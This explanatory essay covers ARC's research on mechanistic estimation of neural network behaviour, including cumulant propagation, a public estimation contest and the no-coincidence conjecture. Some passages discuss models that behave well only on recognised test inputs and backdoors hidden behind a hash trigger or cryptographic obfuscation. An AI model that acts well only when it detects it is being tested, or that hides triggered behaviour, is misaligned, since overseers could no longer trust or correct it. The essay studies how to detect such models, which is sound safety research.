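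Christiano claims in *Returning to ARC* that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does. This is stronger than the 2025 principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match simple sampling.

### Estimators with a computing budget

A former ARC researcher argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC had no clear rule for what an explanation should cover. Some facts have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" often following "Barack" in English text. An explanation of limited size also has to leave things out, and nobody knew how to decide which parts of a network's behavior to include. Christiano agrees that this was a worry. At the time, ARC was prepared to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, and he asks why it should not also accept "the model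 tells the truth" as a brute fact.

In 2026 Christiano replied with a new statement of the goal. ARC used to imagine one estimator, G(X | π), and now imagines a family, Gₘ(X | π), where m is the amount of computation available. As before, the explanation π has to explain only structure, so it can be empty for a network with random weights. For a network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about the network. Someone who asks a question so specific that it takes n bits to state may have to add another n bits of advice.

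This removes the need to ration space in the explanation. Details with no structure don't go into π at all, and Gₘ works them out gradually as m increases. ARC also now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and it accepts facts without explanation only when they come from data about the outside world. It therefore now has to explain the value of a queen. Christiano describes the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". He also accepts that they make the agenda look much more ambitious, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational system by calling the behavior a brute fact.

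## What has been achieved for networks with random weights?

ARC's strongest result is about networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC give an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. They proved that for wide enough networks, the algorithm needs less computation than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the larger plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

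The networks are MLPs with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces a negative weighted sum with zero. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs from one with mean 0 and variance 1. By symmetry, each output averages zero over all random networks. The algorithm has to work out how far from zero the outputs of one particular network are.

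### Following a distribution through the layers

A very small network shows what the algorithm has to keep track of. Suppose one standard normal input z reaches two neurons, with weights 1 and −1. They output ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the sum of these is |z|, the size of z without its sign. The variance of |z| is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. Each neuron's output has variance 0.341, so presuming that the two are independent gives 0.682 for the sum, nearly twice the right answer. The outputs are in fact linked, because one is zero whenever the other is positive. Their covariance is −0.159, and the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance:

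0.6817 − 2 × 0.1592 = 0.3633, which matches the exact value up to rounding.

The mistake would carry over into the next layer. Suppose a third neuron adds the two outputs, subtracts 0.798 so that the total averages zero, and applies ReLU. If the total followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.399 times the total's standard deviation. This formula gives 0.329 with the variance from presumed independence and 0.240 with the correct variance. The exact answer is 0.241. The small remaining error arises because |z| does not follow a bell curve.

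Cumulants are the numbers that describe all of this. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness, and are all zero for a normal distribution. To get the average of a product from cumulants, one divides the variables into groups in every possible way, multiplies the groups' cumulants, and adds up the results. For two variables this gives

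E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X) is the average of X and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Setting the last term to zero is exactly the presumption of independence. Setting a higher-order cumulant to zero is the same kind of default for a larger group of variables.

Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network one layer at a time, up to some maximum order K. When K is 2, it works as follows:

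1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Multiply by the layer's table of weights W. The list of averages μ becomes Wμ, and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
3. Treat each neuron's sum as a bell curve with the tracked average and variance, and calculate the average and variance of its output after ReLU.
4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first sum is positive and by the probability that the second is.
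5. Repeat for every layer, and return the averages at the end.

The estimate is exact for networks with one hidden layer because the sums passed to ReLU are normally distributed. In deeper layers the sums are only approximately normal, and tracking third- or fourth-order cumulants corrects for the difference.

Step 4 is a shortcut that keeps only the first term of a series. It works for weakly correlated neurons. At width 256, a typical correlation is around 1/16, which makes the shortcut wrong by about 2%. It fails for a neuron paired with itself. It would give the variance of ReLU(z) as 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width, which is why step 3 calculates variances separately. Wu and colleagues extended this special treatment to every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the next order up. Without these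 two changes, the error stops shrinking as networks get wider, and sampling does better.

Parts of the method are old. Researchers have had formulas for passing averages and variances through a network since at least 1999, and ARC proposed the general version in 2022. The general version does not respect proofs, but ARC's newer goal of beating sampling doesn't require that. ARC says it found the details that make the method accurate only because it had reorganized its research around this goal.

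### The theorems and their conditions

Running a network once takes about n² operations per layer, because each layer has n² weights. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach an average squared error of about ε², so with a fixed number of layers it takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their algorithm reaches the same accuracy in time of the same order. A second version stores the third- and higher-order cumulants in compressed form and takes time of order n/ε². This is faster than sampling by a factor of n, apart from constants that the theorem does not specify.

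The theorems require the number of layers to stay fixed as the width n grows. They also require a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would remove this restriction. The theorems allow the error to shrink as fast as any fixed inverse power of the width, but no faster. The faster version also requires ε² to be of order 1/n² or smaller, which at width 256 is roughly the accuracy of 65,000 samples. The guarantee is for the average over random weights, so the algorithm may do badly on a particular network.

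The gain comes from the error falling quickly as K rises. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error of order 1/n^K. Stopping at covariances (K = 2) therefore gives an error of order 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs to match that, while this method takes about as much computation as n runs. However, these results are about very large n. Logical induction's guarantees have a similar weakness, but ARC's algorithm is fast enough to test on real networks.

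### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To get the correct answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs, far more than the tested methods' compute budgets allowed. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement on sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, gained at most a factor of about ten. Results were similar with GELU and tanh activations.

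The algorithm's advantage was clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if the neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For an event with a probability below 1 in 5,695, that many runs give a worse estimate than always guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than that, at around two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

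These events are rare simply because they require a sum with a roughly bell-shaped distribution to land far from its average. A model that misbehaves only when it detects a particular cue would be a harder case, but random weights are very unlikely to produce one.

The estimates can also guide training, because we can compute how a small change in each weight would change them, and gradient descent needs only that. In a method they call mechanistic distillation, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, each with four hidden layers, by lowering the estimated average difference between their outputs. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the trained network's weights stop being random.

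The comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because a small share of its operations takes up most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. Depth is a more basic problem. They conjecture that the squared error of a Kth-order estimate grows like (L/n)^K for a network with L layers of width n, so doubling the number of layers would make a third-order estimate's squared error eight times as large. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, their algorithms began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

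### Half-spaces and random products

ARC also reports relatively general methods, competitive with sampling, for averages of random products. Half-spaces give a simple example of such an average. A flat boundary through the center of a space divides it into two half-spaces. Suppose we choose several boundaries at random and pick one side of each. A random point then gets a 1 for each boundary where it falls on the chosen side and a 0 for each where it does not. The product of these numbers is 1 only when the point is on the chosen side of every boundary, so the average of the product is the probability of that happening.

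With two half-spaces, presuming independence gives a probability of 1/4 that a point lies in both. If the half-spaces face directions 60 degrees apart, the exact probability for normally distributed points is 1/3. The directions have a correlation ρ of 1/2, and adding a single correction, ρ/(2π), raises the estimate to 0.330. For more half-spaces there is generally no simple exact formula, so an estimator has to combine many such corrections, as cumulant propagation does for neurons.

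The methods cover several estimation problems, so ARC's success does not depend entirely on one kind of network, but all of the problems are random.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts programming competitions, opened a public contest to improve on the MLP algorithm. In the *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants submitted programs that took the weights of a random ReLU network and a budget of arithmetic operations, and returned an estimate of each neuron's average output. Any method was allowed, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

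The warm-up round of the White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with eight layers. Phase 1 raised this to 32, which made depth the main difficulty (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The last round used wider networks with 16 layers.

| Round | Width | Layers | Budget per network (operations) | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May 28 | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
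| Phase 1, from June 18 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until October 17 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In both prize rounds, a program's score was its average squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below 10% counted as 10%. Lower scores are better. Running plain random sampling more times doesn't improve its score, because doubling the number of runs halves the error but doubles the share of the budget used. Four fifths of the prize money was for the best scores. The rest was for algorithmic ideas, and in Phase 2 it was for the entry that did most to advance ARC's research on mechanistic estimation.

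AIcrowd ranks the entries for prizes by rerunning them on networks no contestant has seen. It scheduled the announcement of winners for November 15. The scores below come from the public leaderboard and contestants' own tests, so they may differ from the final scores.

### Test points that ignore the network

Many of the best published entries in Phase 1 still ran the network, but on a fixed set of 66,048 carefully arranged inputs instead of random ones. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes the simplest version, which uses the same inputs for every network, regardless of its weights.

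The method relies on the fact that doubling the input of these networks doubles the output. Only the direction of an input therefore matters, and averaging over normally distributed inputs reduces to averaging over the surface of a sphere. A well-chosen set of points on a sphere gives the exact average for simple functions. For example, the six points where the x, y and z axes meet a sphere of radius 1 give an average of 1/3 for x², which is correct. For x⁴ they also give 1/3, but the correct average is 1/5. The contest's 66,048 points lie on a sphere in 256 dimensions and give the exact average for every polynomial up to degree five. A network's output is more complicated than such a polynomial, so some error remains.

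skye_nygaard's entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than plain random sampling, which scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. A faster way of multiplying matrices accounts for a good part of this gain, because it cut the entry's computation by about a third without changing its error. skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, used the same points and made some use of the weights. That program calculates the first layer's averages and the second layer's variances exactly, and it skips most of the work for neurons that rarely produce anything but zero. It scored about 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 new networks.

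ARC's method did poorly at this depth. When skibidi toilet ran cumulant propagation on the 32-layer networks, tracking covariances gave an average squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. This was about as accurate as running 600 random inputs, and took as much compute as running about 500. Adding third-order cumulants reduced the error to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly the accuracy of 6,000 random inputs, but took as much compute as running nearly 200,000, three times the whole budget.

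Other contestants had similar experiences. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a team that started with a method based on covariances and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better. Two other teams did worse than plain random sampling. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a program to carry cumulants and other information through all 32 layers, and scored about 1.95 × 10⁻⁶. Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, modified ARC's algorithm, fitted some of its constants to data, and scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶.

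jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, collected the contestants' results. In this summary, Team Puffi's estimator had less than a quarter of the error of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times the error of the fixed points. Information from the weights was more useful as a supplement to running the network. In another entry, Team Puffi calculated what the ninth layer's averages should be and used the difference from the measured averages to correct the final answer. This reduced the error by about 18%.

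### What the fixed points imply

The fixed points involve little or no randomness, but a method that relies on them is still not mechanistic in ARC's sense. It runs the network on 66,048 inputs and assumes that the average over all other inputs is about the same. This assumption is safe for random networks, because nobody designed the weights with the points in mind. It would be unsafe for a model that could recognize the test points and behave well only on them. So the Phase 1 results show that a method can win on efficiency without providing the protection against deceptive alignment that ARC wants.

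They are also fairly weak evidence against ARC's expectation about which methods would win. The matching sampling principle predicts only that some mechanistic estimator can keep up with sampling on deep networks, not that cumulant propagation can or that contestants would find a better method in two months.

According to jamesrahenry, another contestant proved that in the limit of very wide 32-layer networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 points could do more than about 0.02% better, as long as no point counts negatively toward the average. Any large improvement at that number of points therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the weights. One entry may have achieved such an improvement. After AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low errors, the new leader's error was about a fifth of that of the fixed points, but as of mid-August nobody had published an explanation of how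 it worked.

Whether an analytic estimate beats sampling depends on width as much as depth. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic estimate with random sampling that used the same amount of computation. At width 64, sampling was already more accurate at 24 layers, while at width 1,024 the analytic estimate stayed more accurate until at least 48. The Phase 1 networks, with width 256 and 32 layers, were close to the point where the two methods tie.

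AIcrowd acknowledged in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods were mostly variations of sampling. The organizers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance, and the ranking changed. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an entry that tracks third-order cumulants and was in about tenth place in September. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 200 times better than plain sampling on the same networks. The published Phase 1 methods had beaten plain sampling by less than a factor of ten.

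Part of 504aldo's gain came from more efficient computation, since ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. Another part came from approximating fourth-order cumulants, which took too much computation to track in full. 504aldo found that the important part of them was roughly the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer, and using this shortcut halved the error. 504aldo fitted the numbers to eight example networks and does not know why the relationship holds, so this step generalizes from measurements and does not follow from the weights alone. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction. ARC had hoped to learn from the contest whether language models could make progress on its problems when there was a score to improve.

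Taken together, the results fit Wu and colleagues' conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width.

| Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Cumulant methods compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | about 1,000 times more efficient |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | about 10 to 100 times more efficient |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 200 times better score |
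| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | start to lose at fourth order |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | about equal at second order, far behind at third |

Under the conjecture, a third-order estimate's squared error is 512 times larger at a ratio of 1/8 than at 1/64. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the rows compare different versions of the algorithm, but the pattern suggests that depth alone does not make the method fail. The method can handle a 16-layer network if the network is wide enough. The theorems apply to any fixed depth, so they cover this case in principle, but they give no minimum width for a given depth.

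The matching sampling principle is harder to satisfy because it covers every architecture, including deep and narrow ones. Wu and colleagues list two such cases as open problems: networks whose depth grows without limit, and networks of fixed width as the allowed error shrinks toward zero. They believe it is possible to find a sampling-free method whose error does not grow with depth. Until someone finds one, ARC's base case is complete only for networks that are wide relative to their depth.

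## Does every behavior have an explanation that can be found?

An estimator can handle random weights without an explanation, because the presumption of independence is nearly right for them. Training selects weights for behavior that this presumption would never predict, so ARC then needs an explanation to exist and a way to find it. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, one from which someone could predict the result without running the computation. He gives less than even odds that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

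He supports the first bet with the record of mathematics and physics, where experiments sometimes give unexpected results. For example, simulated billiard balls may gather at one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to work 1% of the time may work 99% of the time. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough for their calculations to agree with the experiment. He sees neural networks as far more complex than these systems but not different in kind.

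To support the second bet, he notes that mathematicians found thousands of phenomena by hand and could reliably explain them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviors, so perhaps it can also find their explanations, once someone knows how to set up the search. The historical record may make this look easier than it is, because people tend to notice patterns in subjects they already partly understand, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss.

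### Outrageous coincidences

The first bet rests on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He uses it to explain mathematicians' confidence in unproved statements. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of them, there would have to be a reason, and nobody sees any sign of one.

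Some strange patterns turn out to be real. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Among the primes up to a given number, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave remainder 1, although the two kinds are equally common in the long run. This happens because the count that balances evenly includes the squares of primes, at half weight, as well as the primes themselves. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes with that remainder fall a little short.

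An explanation too long to write down would be useless, so ARC adds to Gowers's principle the claim that the explanation, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement of the regularity. For a network, the explanation would be about as long as the list of weights.

One version of the claim that every behavior has an explanation is easy to prove. Suppose only one in 2ᵏ possible settings of the weights has some simply described property. Any one of these settings can be identified by its place in a list of them all, which takes about k fewer bits than writing out the weights. Any surprising property therefore makes a shorter description possible, as Michael Winer of ARC points out. But making the list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a small network. The hard question is whether there are short explanations that a computer can use in a reasonable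 time.

### A conjecture about circuits

In 2025 ARC turned this question into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can run backward, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

It would be an outrageous coincidence for a typical circuit to have property P. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The probability that there are none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and for general n it is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits do have P for a reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

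The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a program that receives a circuit C and advice π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always returns 1. A verifier could test for that without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with P, because inputs that violate P can be too rare to find.

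The 99% matters because if V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. The two are connected because, for any puzzle, one can build a circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

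ARC's verifier, V, may make mistakes, as long as it makes few on random circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different cases matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so P holds with a probability of about 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that satisfy P, and it will probably also accept those that don't, since there is no visible difference between them.

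The conjecture is weaker than the belief that motivated it. It covers one property of one kind of circuit, and V might accept advice that does not describe any structure in the circuit. The conjecture also does not address how hard the advice is to find, so it is relevant only to the first of Christiano's bets.

ARC suspects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Refuting it with a counterexample is also hard, because a critic who presented an inexplicable circuit would need some way of knowing that it had the property, and that knowledge might itself serve as the advice. But ARC's Eric Neyman told a reader that someone could also refute the conjecture by showing that every verifier misses some circuit, without being able to say which.

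There is little evidence so far. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small circuits with the property, using a method this reader had suggested, the reason they had it was obvious. Small circuits have little room for less obvious reasons. ARC also studied a simpler problem, counting triangles in random graphs, and found that the principle held there, but only because the setting was too simple to be informative. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. This makes the conjecture more important but no more likely to be true.

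### From circuits to networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. They needed random networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Otherwise, a property that looks like a coincidence might be common among them.

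ReLU networks do not qualify, because a deep random one treats almost all inputs alike. In a very wide network, the correlation between the signals produced by two uncorrelated inputs rises to 0.32 after one layer, then to 0.49 and 0.60, and eventually approaches 1. This happens because ReLU's average output is positive, about 0.399 for a standard normal input. If every neuron subtracts that amount, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and eventually approaches 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show that correlations approach 0 for a nonlinear activation function exactly when its average output is zero, as it is for tanh. Their calculation uses an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width.

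They then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input makes every output negative. This version needs a small repair because the property is probably too common. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the presumption of independence predicts one such input on average and a 37% chance of none. If that is right, no verifier could accept all the networks with the property and still reject 99% of random ones. Defining the property over only half of the outputs would make it rare enough.

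Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They argue that if ARC's original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Coin flips and the Riemann hypothesis

Winer's example of a mechanistic estimate uses the Liouville function, which assigns each whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has the value −1. The values for 1 through 10 are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1, which add up to 0. One prediction about the function's sum has both a short heuristic argument and a complete proof.

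The presumption of independence treats these values as coin flips. The sum of N coin flips is typically about √N in size. For the numbers up to 2³⁰, that is about 33,000, which is tiny for a sum of a billion terms.

This prediction is essentially the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is usually stated as a claim about where a certain function equals zero, but it is equivalent to the claim that the sum grows more slowly than N raised to any fixed power above 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof written with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

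A paragraph of heuristic reasoning and 17 million lines of proof thus reach nearly the same conclusion. This supports ARC's decision not to ask for proofs, since a convincing reason can be far shorter than a proof. But the proof takes a different route from the coin-flip argument. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), its one hard step uses advanced tools from number theory to bound certain sums over primes, and standard methods then derive the hypothesis from that bound.

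The example is also less relevant to trained networks than it looks. The coin-flip argument predicts a small sum because nobody has pointed to any structure that would make it large, and an estimator could make that default prediction without advice. For a trained network, the default prediction fails, and someone has to explain why. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, ARC would have had a coincidence to explain. Its truth removes only this particular threat to the principle.

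A finer pattern in the same function is a better test. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that the running total never rises above zero after the first term. It first rises above zero at N = 906,150,257. A running total of fair coin flips would stay at or below zero for that long only once in tens of thousands of attempts, so the pattern needs an explanation. The explanation is that the perfect squares contribute a steady term of about −0.68√N to the total, which the fluctuations only occasionally overcome. Here the default is slightly wrong and a short argument corrects it, as ARC would hope.

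The Riemann hypothesis only limits the sum of the Liouville values and does not imply that they are independent. A sequence that strictly alternates between +1 and −1 also has a small sum, although each value determines the next. The independence that Winer's estimator presumes is therefore still an assumption, although he wrote before the proof appeared that it would follow from the hypothesis.

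### The Hadamard conjecture

The former ARC researcher who doubts that anyone can create a formal language for heuristic arguments also finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though somewhat plausible. At ARC, he and his colleagues examined many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a simple heuristic argument for them. But he was not convinced that the arguments were always as simple as the statements, for example in the case of the Basel problem, the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. Nobody could settle the question, because measuring the length of an explanation requires a formal language for explanations.

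The example that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For example, the rows of one 4 × 4 matrix are

+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the number of rows must be a multiple of 4. The conjecture is that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. The former researcher thinks this more or less commits ARC to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation. He called this an awkward belief for an alignment agenda to depend on.

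A rough calculation shows why the case is difficult. A matrix with 668 rows has 222,778 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their positions about 3% of the time. If we presume the pairs are independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is about 10^(−202,000), so there should be none.

In August 2026, however, Alpöge and two collaborators, working with Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 that were still open, starting with 668. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified them in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* and listed 95 sizes up to 10,000 that remain open, the smallest being 2,396. The general conjecture is also still open.

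The structure of the new matrices explains why the calculation does not apply to them. The one with 668 rows consists mostly of blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, with a few more rows and columns as a border. Four sequences of 166 signs determine the blocks, and the repetition leaves only 83 separate conditions on these 664 free signs. The presumption of independence then predicts about 10⁹⁹ solutions. So there is a short explanation for this size, but it does not extend to the whole conjecture, because the number of conditions grows in proportion to the number of signs and each condition becomes harder to meet. Above roughly 170,000 rows, the same calculation predicts no solutions of this kind.

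The new matrices are evidence against the second bet, because finding them did not require explaining them. The announcement gave the signs but not the method used to find them. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) reports checking the result on a phone and agrees with critics who complained about the missing explanation.

Egan and colleagues later recovered part of the answer from the matrices. For five of the sizes, the sequences behind the blocks have an unusually even mix of frequencies. Under a statistical model, at most one solution in 2⁵⁷ would have such an even mix by chance, so the search had probably considered only such sequences. This inference applies the no-coincidence principle. But the sequences for 668 rows contain no such clue.

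The conjecture may matter less for networks than for mathematics in general, because it covers infinitely many sizes and ARC needs to explain only one finite network at a time. Still, a claim about every input to a network covers too many cases to check one by one.

### Structure that cryptography can hide

A behavior may have a good explanation that is impossible to find in the finished weights. Suppose a network behaves well unless the SHA-256 hash of its input matches a stored string. The person who planted this trigger could explain it in one line. Anyone who reads the weights can see the stored string, but they have no practical way to work out which input produces it, or whether any input does.

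Cryptographers have a much more general method called indistinguishability obfuscation. It rewrites programs so that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one a rewritten version came from. This hides whatever made a tidy program easier to explain than a tangled one with the same outputs. Winer says most cryptographers believe such rewriting is possible, and he accepts that analyzing weights hidden this way would be hopeless in the worst case.

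An obfuscated program still has a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the steps that scrambled it, but that explanation may be hard to find from the scrambled program alone. ARC therefore wants to record each structure as it enters the weights during training, which is why one form of its matching sampling principle pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm. Suppose a model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators and also that it destroys the ozone layer. If the explanation gains both facts as the model learns them, the estimate of the probability of catastrophe can account for a plan that exploits them, even if no human knows the chemistry.

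A complete record of training is not necessarily a useful explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fit into a short program that determines every weight. But to learn anything about the weights from this program, someone would have to repeat the whole training. Winer suggests adding a longer program that reproduces the weights faster, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. He describes these ideas as half-baked and admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

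It is also unclear how often gradient descent produces obfuscated networks. The cryptographic results don't establish this, because they concern programs that someone obfuscated on purpose. Explanations might be recoverable from finished weights if obfuscation is rare. If it is common, ARC would have to be present from the start of training, which developers might not allow. The former ARC researcher asked what would happen if a company was only doing further training on a model it had built years earlier. He understood ARC to say that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

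### A comparable bet about agency

Agent foundations also depends on an explanation existing, in this case a theory of agency compact enough for people to understand, like the theories of motion and computation. Such a theory may not exist, because "agent" could be a word like "weed", useful in practice but applied to things with no common inner structure.

The no-coincidence principle gives this bet some support. Evolution and gradient descent are very different processes, yet both have produced systems that pursue goals across many situations, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Richens and colleagues gave part of an explanation when they proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. But the principle implies only that some reason exists, and that reason may be long or may differ between a bacterium, a person and a language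 model.

Agent foundations is making the bolder bet here. ARC can accept an explanation with a trillion parameters that no human will ever read, while people have to be able to understand a theory of agency. But they need to find that theory only once, whereas ARC needs a method that produces a new explanation for every network, using about as much compute as training the network did. ARC's first bet also has a formal version that someone might refute, while agent foundations researchers have not stated theirs as exactly.

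Obfuscation would be a problem for both programs. Even a complete theory of agency would not reveal an agent inside obfuscated weights, so developers would have to use the theory earlier, when they decide what to train and how.

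## How far do the methods reach into trained networks and real data?

It is unclear how often gradient descent hides the structure of a large network, but researchers can look for structure in trained networks small enough to print on one page. ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of such networks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks perform simple algorithmic tasks on inputs with a known distribution, so their accuracy is a mathematical fact, and explaining it requires no knowledge of the outside world.

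### Finding the second-largest number

AlgZoo covers four kinds of task. ARC has spent by far the most time on one, finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network for this task reads the numbers one at a time and uses a few neurons as its memory. At every step, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' old values, then applies ReLU. After the last number, another set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the network picks the highest-scoring position.

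| Neurons | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | full, by hand |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full, by hand |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

Researchers explained the smallest network by dividing its possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula, then checking the regions one by one. This doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They could then estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling, and design by hand better weights that give 99.99% accuracy.

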